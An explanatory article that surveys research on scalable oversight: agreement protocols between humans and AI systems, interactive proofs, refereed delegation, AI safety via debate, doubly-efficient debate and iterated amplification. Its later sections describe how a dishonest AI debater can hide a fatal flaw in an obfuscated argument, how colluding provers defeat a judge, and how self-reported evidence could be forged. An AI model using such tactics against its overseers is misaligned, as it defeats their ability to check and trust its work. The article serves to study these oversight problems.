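| 3 | AI system | 1.0 for 25, 0.6 for 25, 0.4 for 50 | 0.18 |
| 4 | Reviewer | accepts 1.0 and 0.6 for the 50 still open | 0.18 |

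The squared error of a prediction is the square of its distance from the outcome. The reviewer moved every prediction by 0.2, and the average squared error fell by 0.2², or 0.04. The AI system then moved half of the predictions by 0.2, and the average fell by another 0.02. In general, if the average outcome in a group of cases is v, replacing a prediction of v′ with v lowers the average squared error by (v − v′)².

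The theorem follows from this. As long as the parties are more than ε apart in at least a fraction δ of all cases, each message lowers the average squared error by at least ε²δ. The error always lies between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such messages. Aaronson's proof uses a similar argument but takes the average over the shared prior, while this one takes it over actual outcomes, which the parties therefore have to learn. They can learn whether a program crashes within a month. If the harm takes decades to appear, or nobody notices it, they have no record to be calibrated against.

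As in Aaronson's protocol, the parties take strict turns, so a faster AI system does not reduce the reviewer's share of the messages.

### Who has to be calibrated?

Formally, the human and the AI system must meet the same condition. For the AI system, Collina and colleagues provide an algorithm called Converse, which turns any predictive model into a conversation-calibrated party. Converse first sends the model's prediction. For each later round, it keeps a separate record for every range of human predictions. If the reviewer has just answered 0.8, Converse looks up the programs to which she gave about 0.8 at the same point in earlier conversations, and bases its reply on how many of them failed. This takes very little computation and works however she behaves.

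No algorithm corrects the reviewer. The condition is weaker than perfect rationality, since a Bayesian with a correct prior would satisfy it automatically, but the paper has no experiments showing whether people satisfy it. She could try to learn to satisfy it from records, as Converse does. This takes on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases, multiplied by a constant of nearly 14,000 in the proof. When ε and δ are both 1/4, that is 262,144 cases even without the constant, or about 4,400 hours if she gives one reply per case and each takes a minute. This is a worst-case figure, and a reviewer with good judgement may need far less practice.

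The reviewer's part is also harder than it looks, because Converse stops using the model's data about the case after its first message. Suppose the AI system opens with 0.9 because a program has failed its tests, and the reviewer ignores this and answers 0.5. Converse then looks up earlier programs for which she answered 0.5. If half of them went on to fail, it replies 0.5 and the two agree, although 90 per cent of programs with an opening prediction of 0.9 go on to fail. The theorem excludes this case only because such a reviewer is not conversation-calibrated. The reviewer, not Converse, has to combine the test results with her own knowledge, and she has to do so in her first reply. If she does this perfectly and the cases are similar over time, Converse agrees with her in the third message.

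An AI system alone can guarantee some accuracy, provided that the reviewer is willing to defer to it, but it cannot guarantee agreement. In the proof, a calibrated party's prediction is at least as accurate as the one it answers, apart from small errors, whatever the other party does. If a calibrated AI system has the last word, its prediction will therefore be at least as accurate as the reviewer's latest one, apart from those errors. But the two may never agree, because she can undo the improvement in every round by going back to her first number.

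Software could also run Converse on her side, since the algorithm accepts first predictions from any source, including a person. She would then give one judgement per case, and the software would handle the later messages. But the agreement would be between two programs, and she would still have to take the AI system's opening number into account in her one judgement.

Two variants in the paper reduce the person's work in other ways. In one, the parties recommend actions instead of stating probabilities, so a doctor only has to name the treatment she prefers. The parties agree when each considers the other's choice within ε of the best in expected payoff, which takes at most about 1/(εδ) messages. With both tolerances, ε and δ, at 0.1, that is 100 messages instead of 1,000. However, the AI system has to know how the doctor values each outcome. The other variant covers larger groups. One party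 must be calibrated towards everyone else, but the others only have to be calibrated towards that party. If an AI system takes this central role, a person in a group of ten has to learn about one partner instead of nine.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* bounds the computation of both parties. It doesn't reduce the number of human judgements, and its guarantee depends on the human being calibrated.

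### Pooling what both parties know

Calibrated parties can agree and still leave their best evidence unused, as Alice and Bob did with the dice. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with two random bits. Alice sees one bit, Bob sees the other, and both give a probability of 1/2 that the bits differ.

To exclude such outcomes, the paper first sets a stricter requirement for each party. Each has a class of prediction rules that use only its own evidence, such as all weighted sums of the things it observes, with a limit on the weights. In every group of cases with the same v and v′, the party must predict at least as accurately as the best rule in its class, chosen with hindsight for that group. This condition is called "no conversation swap regret". A reviewer who is only calibrated could ignore what she knows about old hardware, but this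 condition prevents her from doing so if a weighted sum that included it would have predicted more accurately.

The paper's result also requires a link between the parties' evidence, called the weak learning condition. If a rule that uses both parties' evidence beats a constant prediction, some rule that uses only Alice's or only Bob's must also beat it, at least slightly. The random bits violate this condition because each bit is useless without the other. Weighted sums satisfy it because if neither party's observations correlate with the outcome, no weighted sum of them can.

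Together these conditions ensure that the final predictions are about as accurate as the best weighted sum of everything both parties observe, although neither has seen the other's evidence. Suppose a joint rule could improve on predictions that meet the first condition for both parties. Then the joint rule must beat those predictions in some group of cases that all have the same prediction v. By the weak learning condition, one party has a rule of its own that also beats v in that group, which contradicts the first condition. Collina and colleagues extend this result to a single conversation between two Bayesians, whatever common prior they share.

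The parties have to talk to each other, because the paper proves that combining their separate predictions by a formula may not be enough, even when the best rules are all linear. For example, suppose Alice's scale shows a parcel's weight plus an error, and Bob knows only the error. On his own, Bob predicts the average weight whatever the error is, so averaging his first prediction with Alice's doesn't help. But once he hears her prediction, he can subtract the error.

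The messages are short however much evidence they are based on, and each party only has to learn from its own data. But the conversations must get longer as cases accumulate to close the gap to the best joint rule, and the person faces a stricter test than before. A doctor who goes by a patient's mood or smell must do as well as the best weighted sum of those impressions, in every group of cases. The weak learning condition is just as important, because without it the parties can meet their individual standards and still do worse than a joint rule.

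### Conversations that a machine designs

Bedaywi and colleagues look for a short conversation that leads to a good decision, without requiring agreement. They prove that whenever the weak learning condition holds, for any achievable decision quality, some protocol reaches it using a number of bits that does not depend on the number of possible observations. Finding such a protocol is difficult because, even if Alice sends only one bit, there are as many candidate protocols as there are ways to divide her possible observations into two sets.

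The algorithm starts from the joint probabilities of all observations and the payoff of every action. For each party, it picks a limited number of sets of observations and treats observations that belong to the same sets as equivalent. It chooses the sets so that this coarsening barely reduces the value of any short conversation. A party then reports only which sets its observation belongs to. For a person, this amounts to a yes-or-no questionnaire. The machine does the heavy computation needed to write it, and she can answer without having to think about what the AI system believes.

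The questionnaire can be long. If the best possible protocol needs c bits to reach some payoff, theirs comes within ε of that payoff with a number of bits of order

2^c · min(m, 2^c)/ε²,

where m is the number of actions. With c = 5, two actions and ε = 0.1, this is 6,400 bits, ignoring constants. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. The paper proves that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can always find a protocol for perfect decisions with fewer than 2^(c−2) bits.

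Agreement protocols can do much worse. Parties that agree at once may get a payoff of only 2^(−c/2), and the paper guarantees no more to parties that keep talking until their chosen action will never change again. With a million possible observations, reaching that point can take about a million steps, whereas a party could send its whole observation in 20 bits.

This approach limits how much the two parties communicate and keeps the design work manageable, but it assumes that somebody can list every possible observation and its probability in advance. That is realistic for test results. A reviewer's sense that a piece of code looks careless is harder to list, and the protocol cannot use observations that are not listed.

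### Several AI systems with different aims

Until now, all parties have reported their beliefs honestly. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) considers a person, Alice, who consults several AI systems that each aim to influence what she does. She talks to each system privately for a limited number of rounds, then chooses an action. Every party has a utility function that scores each combination of her action and the true state of the world from 0 to 1.

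The condition is that some weighted average of the systems' utility functions, plus a constant, is within ε of Alice's everywhere, so none of the systems needs to share her aims. Suppose Alice is a doctor choosing between drugs A and B, and her utility is the benefit to the patient. One system scores the benefit plus 0.2 if she prescribes A, and the other scores the benefit plus 0.2 if she prescribes B. The average is the benefit plus 0.1 whichever drug she picks, so subtracting 0.1 gives her utility exactly and ε is 0. If she may also prescribe no drug, the average scores each drug 0.1 too high relative to that option, and the best constant leaves an ε of 0.05.

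The provider of each system commits to a rule for how it will converse, much as a company fixes a model's weights before release. Alice learns all the rules and chooses her best response. In a Nash equilibrium, no provider would gain by changing only its own rule. If a perfectly aligned system could lead Alice to the best action that everyone's information supports, then in every Nash equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would with that system. With the no-drug option, she loses at most 0.1.

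To see why, suppose one provider switches to the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned system would use. Alice would then learn the best action and take it, whichever provider had switched. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so each provider's utility is at least as high now as it would be if Alice took that action. Any weighted average of the providers' utilities is therefore also at least as high now, and one such average is nearly Alice's own utility. So Alice already does about as well as she would with the aligned system.

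Even with the limit on rounds, Alice must simulate the systems, because she has to know how each would answer every message and plan her questions accordingly. Two further results in the paper require less of her. In one, she truthfully reports how good she expects each action to be and then chooses with some randomness, favouring the actions she expects to be better. She still does nearly as well as with an aligned system, provided that such a system could teach her the approximate value of every action. In the other, she tries out each system, works out how well she would do with it on average, and afterwards uses only the best one. This requires no assumption about how the information is distributed, and after the trial period she has only one conversation per decision.

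All three results require the biases to cancel. The experiments test this condition by comparing the best single system with the best weighted average. In one, a language model with a hand-written prompt stood in for the human and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios, and up to 100 rephrasings of the prompt stood in for the AI systems. Another used average human film ratings as the human's utility, and a third used people's answers to opinion surveys. In every case the best weighted average matched the human substantially better than the best single system did. Some gain is automatic, since a weighted average can put all its weight on one system, but these gains were larger than that. The survey data are the most informative, because the opinions came from real people and the systems were not just variations on one prompt. In simulations of the game in which Alice picks a single system, she always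 did at least as well as the theory predicted.

None of this helps if the systems share a bias. If every provider earns more when Alice keeps using its product, no average of their aims will be neutral about whether she should. A Nash equilibrium also rules out gains only for a provider that acts alone, so the theorem does not protect her if providers collude.

### A receiver with five memory states

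In *Asymmetric Rationality* (Liu and Miao, 2025), the weaker party, a receiver with a finite number of memory states, moves first by designing a protocol. A fully rational sender, who knows the truth but wants the same decision whatever the truth is, then responds to it. Suppose a company wants a reviewer to approve a program whether or not it is safe. The company can run another test or stop, but it cannot forge or hide a result. Each test is right 70 per cent of the time. The reviewer can remember only which of five states she is in: reject, leaning against, undecided, leaning for, or approve.

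If she moves up one state after a good result and down one after a bad result, and decides by her current state when the tests stop, the company can control the decision by testing until a lucky streak brings her to "approve" and then stopping. Liu and Miao prove that her best defence is to make "approve" and "reject" final, and to reject the program if the company stops in any other state. The company then gains nothing by stopping early, so she sees all the evidence she wants. But she also ignores any evidence that comes after her decision, even if it would have shown the decision was wrong.

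If safe and unsafe programs are equally likely, this simple version gives the right decision 84.5 per cent of the time. She can do better by adding randomness. When she is leaning towards approval and sees another good result, she approves only with a small probability and otherwise stays where she is. She treats rejection the same way. A final decision then usually takes many results pointing in the same direction, so the randomness partly makes up for her lack of memory.

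| Probability of taking the final step | Correct decisions | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 91.5% | 23 |
| 0.01 | 92.6% | 215 |

The limit is 92.7 per cent. With an impartial source of test results it would be 96.7 per cent, which is also the limit against the company if she has six memory states. Liu and Miao show that, in general, guarding against a strategic sender takes exactly one extra memory state.

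This model limits memory but puts no penalty on reading test results, and the last column of the table does not affect the receiver's payoff. At a minute per result, the reviewer spends about three and a half minutes per program with the simple version and more than three and a half hours with the most hesitant one, for a gain of eight percentage points. With hesitation, two reviewers who follow the same protocol and see the same results can also reach opposite final decisions, and the probability of this does not fall to zero as their accuracy approaches the limit.

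The most important assumption here is that the company cannot forge or hide results, because this lets the reviewer take every result at face value. An AI system that writes its own account of the evidence could forge or hide results, so a reviewer who relies on that account also needs a way to check it.

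## How can a judge check work it could not afford to do?

Suppose an AI system does the equivalent of a year's analysis and reports a conclusion. It could have made a mistake at any step or invented its results, and the person who receives the report doesn't have a year to repeat the work. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s, usually with two machines in place of the AI system and the person. One machine, called the prover, does a long computation and reports a result. The judge, called the verifier, has much less time to check it.

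Some claims come with evidence that is easy to check. Suppose a prover claims that a van can visit 1,000 towns once each and return to its starting point, using only the roads on a given map. Finding such a route may take an enormous search, but once the prover writes it down, the judge only has to look up 1,000 roads and confirm that no town is missing. Problems whose solutions are quick to check like this form the class NP. If the prover claims instead that no such route exists, nobody knows of a short list it could write down as evidence.

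### Proof by question and answer

An interactive proof replaces the written evidence with a conversation. The judge asks questions, some of them random, and the prover answers. The protocol must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the judge of a true claim. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the judge of a false one.

Random questions can turn one small error into a visible contradiction. Suppose the prover multiplies two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. To check the claimed product *C*, the judge picks a random list *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *r* and then *A* by the result, and separately multiplies *C* by *r*. If *C* is correct, the two answers are the same. If even one entry of *C* is wrong, they differ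 with probability at least 1/2. Each check takes about three million multiplications, so ten checks with new random lists take about 30 million, and a wrong product passes all ten less than once in a thousand times.

Early research on interactive proofs focused on problems so hard that even an honest prover needed an impractical amount of computing. In *Delegating Computation* (2017), a full version of work first presented in 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum looked for proofs that an honest prover could produce with a practical amount. Their examples include volunteer projects that send pieces of a large computation to strangers' home computers, where a malicious volunteer could report that a stretch of radio data contains nothing of interest without having checked it.

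Their main theorem applies to a computation written as a circuit with S gates in d layers, where each gate needs only results from earlier layers. The circuit must be regular enough for a program with very little memory to generate it. The honest prover's time is polynomial in S, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of S. On an n-bit input, the judge's time is of order n times a polynomial in d and log S. However much computing power a dishonest prover has, the judge accepts a false claim in one run with probability at most 1/2, and 20 runs reduce this to about one in a million.

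How much work the judge saves depends on the number of layers in the circuit. A circuit that adds a million numbers in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on, needs only 20 layers. But if each of a million steps needs the result of the one before, there are a million layers, and checking the proof may take the judge longer than doing the computation.

These proofs also rewrite the computation as algebra, much as the check on *C* relies on the rules of multiplication, but no one has a formula for whether a person would find a contract clause unfair. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the best-known theorems about interactive proofs are false for computations that use a black box, a component that gives outputs for inputs but whose workings nobody can inspect. Human judgement is such a component. They propose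 having two provers compete.

### Twenty halvings

With two provers, a judge can settle a dispute over a long computation without any algebra. Suppose the provers are two machines, Alice and Bob. They run the same program for a million steps from the same starting state and report different results. Bob is honest, but the judge doesn't know this.

The judge asks Alice and Bob for the state of the program after step 500,000. If their answers match, the first disagreement must come later. If they differ, it must have come at or before that step. Either way, the judge rules out half of the steps and asks about the middle of the remaining half. Suppose Alice's record first differs from Bob's at step 637,412.

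| Halving | Judge asks about step | Do the provers agree? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | yes | 500,001 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | no | 500,001 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | yes | 625,001 to 750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | no | 625,001 to 687,500 |
| … | | | |
| 20 | | | 637,412 |

Twenty halvings are enough because 2 to the power 20 is slightly more than a million. The provers now agree on the state before step 637,412 and disagree on the state after it. The earlier state must be correct because Bob, who is honest, vouches for it. The judge runs this one step and sees who is right. If a person judged every step at a minute each, a million steps would take almost two years without a break. With halving, software can compare the provers' answers, and the person spends one minute judging the one disputed step. A computation of a billion steps needs 30 halvings and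 still leaves only one step to judge.

This method is called refereed delegation. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed it in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) for a client that hires several cloud servers without knowing which ones to trust. The client gets the correct answer if at least one server is honest. A program's state can fill gigabytes of memory, so the protocol relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint and makes it infeasible to find two files with the same fingerprint. The team built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and found it practical on real cloud servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), also describes a single-round protocol for computations with few layers, which works even if the servers have unlimited computing power.

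The honest prover must do the whole computation and keep a record of it. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a version in which any number of parties can join a dispute. Somebody could join the side with the correct result and lose on purpose by lying about an intermediate state. To prevent this, each side must commit at the start to one fingerprint that covers the state after every step. Preparing this fingerprint takes much more work per step than just running the computation, and the parties must store an entry for every step, which can become impractical in a long computation.

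Competition can also reduce the number of expensive measurements. In Canetti, Linder and Wagaman's *Refereed Learning* (2025), a researcher wants to know which of two models better predicts how proteins interact. Checking one prediction means making the proteins in a laboratory and imaging them. To find the better model to within an error of 0.01, the researcher would need on the order of 10,000 experiments alone, about 100 with an earlier method that uses a single untrusted prover, and one with two competing provers. She sends both provers the same list of proteins, and they report the experimental results. If the reports differ, she runs one of the disputed experiments herself and from then on believes the prover who reported that result correctly.

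The provers still have to run the other experiments, and if each runs 10,000, the total doubles. Canetti and his co-authors reduce this number by testing only proteins on which the two models disagree. If the researcher also accepts a model whose error is up to 10 per cent larger than the better one's, each prover needs only about 100 experiments. If she allows this proportional margin but no fixed one, the honest prover may need exponentially many queries to the models, unless it already knows something about them.

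All these protocols need at least one honest prover, or two provers with opposing interests. If Alice and Bob agree on the same false result, the judge has no dispute to narrow down, so never checks any of the steps.

### Debate before a human judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a similar contest for questions in ordinary language. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks as the winner the one that gave the most true, useful information. The proposal depends on the assumption that, with a human judge, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

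"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places. The debate follows a single line of argument, and each debater has a reason to choose the line on which the other is weakest. A debater who drops Alaska halfway and proposes Hawaii loses, because switching concedes the point. Debates can therefore be short even when a complete justification would be huge.

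Irving and colleagues measure how much debate adds by replacing the human with a judge that can do any computation that takes polynomial time. Without debaters, the judge can answer only questions it can work out itself. With one debater who makes one statement, it can also answer the questions in NP. If a second debater may reply, the judge can settle whether some proposal has no successful objection. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

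Halving works here too. There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. Suppose Alice claims 78,499. The judge asks her for separate counts for the numbers below and above 500,000, which must add up to her total. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and they repeat the process. After 20 halvings, Alice is making a false claim about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. In total, the judge has done 20 additions and one test.

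For the primes below 10 to the power 100, the judge would need 333 halvings and one test, which is still easy. But the honest prover has to know the correct counts, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 10 to the power 50 steps. If Bob is the honest one, he also needs the counts to tell which half of Alice's claim is false. A liar can invent numbers without computing anything. The PSPACE result assumes perfect play by provers with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy for what trained systems might do.

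Checking a single step can also fail when the work involves randomness. Suppose Alice simulates an investment that goes up or down with equal probability on each of 1,000 days, and reports that it went up every day. A rise on any one day is plausible, so a judge who examines one day finds nothing wrong, although the probability of 1,000 rises in a row is 1 in 2^1000. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

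The person must also be able to judge the last step. In a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, the dispute may narrow to one inference that uses terms she has never seen. She might still follow its logic, or miss a flaw that neither debater points out. Irving and colleagues regard this as a question for experiments.

One suggestion for saving human time is to train a model to predict the human verdicts and have it judge most of the debates. If judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, this model can be less capable than the debaters and learn from fewer examples. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

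### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out to limit the honest prover's work as well as the judge's. They start from a task such as drafting a contract, in which one misplaced comma can cost millions and only people can judge whether a passage is right. If the contract has 10,000 passages and each takes a minute to judge, a full review takes about 167 hours, which is far too long for one training example.

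In this model, a set of instructions takes T steps to carry out, and some steps consult an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no and represents human judgement. The provers and the judge can all consult it, but only the judge's queries require a real person. The provers are AI systems that have learned to predict human answers, so they use their predictions instead. A debate is doubly efficient if the honest prover needs only polynomial time, the judge needs far less, and the number of human judgements grows slowly or not at all with T. The honest prover must win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

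The simplest protocol assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question:

1. Alice carries out all the instructions and writes down the result of every step, including the human verdict she predicts for each passage.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it depends on, and checks it, with a real human verdict if the step calls for one.

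If Alice's record is correct, every step passes, so Bob cannot win. If its conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by going through the instructions himself. Each honest prover needs time of order T log T. The judge needs time of order *l* log T, where *l* is the length of one question to the oracle, and spends most of it reading the location of the disputed step. The human makes at most one judgement, regardless of whether the contract has 10,000 passages or ten million.

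Alice must not be able to change her record once she sees where Bob is pointing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this kind of checking cross-examination. In other versions, the judge or the opponent questions separate copies of a prover that cannot communicate with each other. This is easy to arrange with a language model by leaving the rest of the debate out of each copy's input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol without cross-examination. It uses halving, so the judge must read roughly log T complete states of the computation, but it still needs only a constant number of human judgements.

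### When people do not always agree

Real judgements vary from person to person. Suppose the instructions are to review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear flaws. Alice must state what share of people would call a study flawed, say 75 per cent. To decide the outcome, each prover draws a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole number from the sum. If Alice draws 0.62 and Bob 0.91, the sum is 1.53, which leaves 0.53. This is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed. As long as one prover draws honestly, the result is random, and Alice can no longer pick a convenient history as she did with the investment.

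Bob may stop the debate at any step and dispute Alice's percentage. The judge then asks a number of people about that one study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75 per cent. In this version, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes errors rarer but requires more judgements.

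The theorem for this version also requires the instructions to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if every human probability changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result changes by less than K times that amount. The judge then needs on the order of K² human judgements, a number that does not grow with the task if K stays the same.

A constant number of judgements can still be large. When K is 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements for a single disputed step, which would take 38 years of nonstop work at a minute each. The proof uses generous constants, and a version that the team verified with a computer proof assistant has different ones, so practical protocols may need far fewer judgements, but the theorem alone does not show that the number is small enough to be practical.

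K can also be large for ordinary tasks. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all of its 1,000 clauses are, and every clause is certain to pass. If the chance for each clause fell to 99.9 per cent, the chance that all pass would drop to 37 per cent. K is about 1,000 here, and K² is a million, while a direct review of the contract needs only 1,000 judgements. Changing the instructions so that three people judge each clause and the majority decides reduces K to about 35, because small changes in individual opinion then tend to cancel out. The number of people per clause needed to keep K small grows only slowly as the contract gets longer, and the provers can simulate these people. The wording of the instructions therefore affects how much human work a debate requires.

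### What the oracle has to be

The provers must predict human judgements very accurately, because the honest prover predicts a human verdict at every step that needs one. As with sampling in Nayebi's protocol, this saves human time only if the model of the person is good enough. If Bob predicts that people would reject a clause and they accept it, he loses the debate even though he was honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough.

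The theorem also takes human judgement as the standard of correctness. It allows for random variation between people, but if most people overlook a kind of loophole, honest provers will predict that they overlook it, and the debate will approve the contract. Each question must also contain everything relevant to its answer. A clause that looks harmless alone may be dangerous in combination with another 200 pages later, so the instructions must include a step that compares the two.

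Finally, there must be an argument that people could check in full if they had the time. The provers can devise a plan and write a justification for it, but the justification must be of polynomial length. A very capable system might reach a correct conclusion that has no such justification. If the provers are given unlimited power to deal with these cases, a dishonest prover may produce arguments that an honest one cannot refute in a reasonable time. This is known as the obfuscated argument problem.

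The number of judgements in the theorem is for one debate. If training takes 100,000 debates and half of them end in a dispute that needs a one-minute verdict, people will spend about 830 hours judging. After training, the two systems still debate, but nobody judges them. The user trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects.

### How many bits must the judge read?

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how much of a debate the judge has to read. The debate is about a yes-or-no question on an input of n bits. Two provers, who both see the input, take turns writing bits. The judge can read any bit of the input or the debate, and can choose each one based on what it has read so far. The question's Debate Query Complexity is the number of bits the judge must be able to read for the honest prover to win every time. The length of the debate does not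 count toward it.

For a question that a circuit with S gates can answer, the judge needs at most

log S + 3

bits, where the logarithm is to base 2. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes the number of one gate that he disputes. For a million gates, this number takes 20 bits to read. The judge then reads Alice's value for that gate and for its two inputs, which makes 23 bits in all. The 20 bits correspond to the 20 halvings, since each halving tells the judge which half contains the error, and Bob's number contains all of these choices at once.

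No protocol can do much better. If a judge reads *k* bits one after another, there are fewer than 2 to the power *k* places where it might look. If the answer can depend on any of the *n* input bits, the judge must be able to look at each of them, so *k* must be at least log₂ *n*. For a million input bits, *k* must be at least 20. A judge that chooses at random where to look, and must be right at least two-thirds of the time, can save at most about three bits.

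The main theorem is that the questions a judge can settle by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a polynomial amount of advice that may depend on the input's length but not its content. The proof uses the same trick. The 2018 result showed that debate can settle any PSPACE problem with a polynomial-time judge. Alice and Bob hold that debate, and Alice then writes out the computation this judge would use to reach its verdict. Bob points to one faulty gate, and the new judge checks only that gate.

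From this, the paper concludes that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. Twenty is the minimum for a question that depends on the whole input, but the theorem allows any constant multiple of it. For example, the method takes 43 bits if the original judge's circuit has n² gates, and 63 if it has n³.

Debate Query Complexity, like a message count, doesn't measure how much effort each item takes. In the circuit with a million gates, 20 of the 23 bits only give the location to check, which software can look up. The other three take a moment to compare. But a person may need half an hour to check a bit that records whether a clause is fair.

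The main theorem also assumes that the judge's reasoning is a circuit that everybody knows. Alice can write out such a circuit gate by gate, but she can't write out the reasoning of a person reading a contract this way. The paper lists as open questions how many bits the judge would need if it had to ask people for value judgements, if its own workings were opaque, or if the provers had limited computing power. Another open question is whether debates between real language models follow the logarithmic pattern.

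### Iterated amplification

In 2018, Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification, a method that makes each human task small without any contest. As Irving and colleagues summarise it, a person who can't answer a question directly splits it into subquestions, an AI system answers these, and the person combines the answers. The system then trains on the original question and the combined answer, so that it can later answer such questions by itself and help with harder ones. The idea is close to factored cognition, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as dividing a difficult task into subtasks that a person can finish in a manageable time.

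Suppose we want to know whether any of 1,024 code files contains a security hole, and a person can either read one file or combine two answers in a minute. Without a trained system, people would read all 1,024 files and combine answers 1,023 times, which takes about 34 hours per question. With amplification, a person splits the question into halves of 512 files each, the system answers for each half, and the person combines the answers. If splitting also takes a minute, she spends two minutes.

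The system must first learn to answer for 512 files. It learns this from examples built on answers for 256 files, and so on down to single files. If it needs 500 examples at every level, people spend 500 minutes reading single files and 1,000 minutes on each of the ten levels above, or 175 hours in total. This is more than five times the work of answering one question by hand, so the method saves work from the sixth question on. Doubling the number of files adds about 17 hours to the one-time training but doubles the work of answering each question by hand.

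The figure of 500 is an assumption. The amount of human work depends mainly on how many examples the system needs, and the theory does not limit that number. To reduce the work further, the scheme trains models to imitate how people split questions and combine answers, so people only have to supply enough examples to train those models.

In amplification, nobody has a reason to look for mistakes. If the system wrongly clears one file, the person who combines the answers sees "no hole" twice and passes that answer on. In a debate, the opponent could win by pointing to that file. Irving and colleagues suggest adding a similar incentive to amplification by training the part that asks subquestions to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

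Debate also needs fewer levels than amplification when there are many options. To choose the best of 1,024 holiday destinations by comparing pairs, amplification needs ten levels and 1,023 comparisons, though the trained system makes nearly all of them. In a debate, Alice names a destination, Bob names a better one if he can, and the judge compares the two.

### Who does the work

In the table below, "no limit" for the dishonest prover means that the guarantee holds however much the prover computes. The prover can also do almost no work, because it can invent its answers. T is the number of steps in the task, and the entries leave out constant factors.

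| Scheme | Honest prover | Dishonest prover | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof for a circuit with S gates and d layers | polynomial in S | no limit | n times a polynomial in d and log S |
| Refereed delegation | all T steps, plus fingerprints | too little power to break the hash function | log T comparisons and one step |
| Refereed learning with error η | 1/η² experiments | no limit | one experiment |
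| Debate (2018) | may be exponential | no limit | polynomial in the length of the question |
| Doubly-efficient debate, consistent judgements | T log T, including predicted human verdicts | no limit | one human judgement |
| Doubly-efficient debate, varying judgements | K²T log T, including predicted human verdicts | no limit | K² human judgements |
| Debate Query Complexity, for PSPACE/poly | may be exponential | no limit | log n bits |
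| Iterated amplification | answers to all subquestions | no opposing prover | one split and one combination per training example |

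## When does cheap checking fail?

The judge has little to do in debate and refereed delegation because an honest prover can point to the error. But if Bob knows that Alice's conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong, the judge has to search for the error.

### A flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

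They also give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend the false claim that a program is safe. She picks a statement that is about as likely to be true as false, such as "the program never runs out of memory", and argues for two steps:

1. The program never runs out of memory.
2. If it never runs out of memory, it is safe.

Exactly one of these is false. If the program does run out of memory, step 1 is false, and step 2 counts as true because its condition is not met. If it never runs out of memory, step 2 is false, because the program is unsafe. Neither debater knows which case holds. Alice then splits each step in a similar way, using new statements that nobody is sure about. A true step always splits into two true ones, and a false step into one true and one false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 steps, only one of which is false.

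Bob may be sure from long experience that the program is unsafe, but he can only guess which half of the argument contains the flaw. To reach the one false step among 1,024, he must guess correctly ten times in a row, which happens on average once in 1,024 debates. A judge who reads 20 random steps has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. For a 95 per cent chance, the judge must read 973 steps. At a minute per step, that takes 16 hours, compared with 17 for the whole argument.

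The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. If the program is safe, Alice may need 1,024 true steps to show it, and a dishonest Bob can claim that one of them must be wrong but that he doesn't know which. In the honest physics arguments, the most the debaters disagreed about any final step was when one was roughly 100 per cent confident in it and the other 96 per cent. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

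Factoring is the clearest example of such a flaw. A quick test can show that a huge number is not prime, while finding its factors may be infeasible. If Alice splits the range of possible factors in two and claims that neither half contains a factor, Bob knows that her claim is false. But to say which half contains a factor, he would have to factor the number, and a widely used form of encryption relies on nobody being able to do that. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could detect this trick because the honest argument is visibly simpler, but they found no such sign in the physics arguments.

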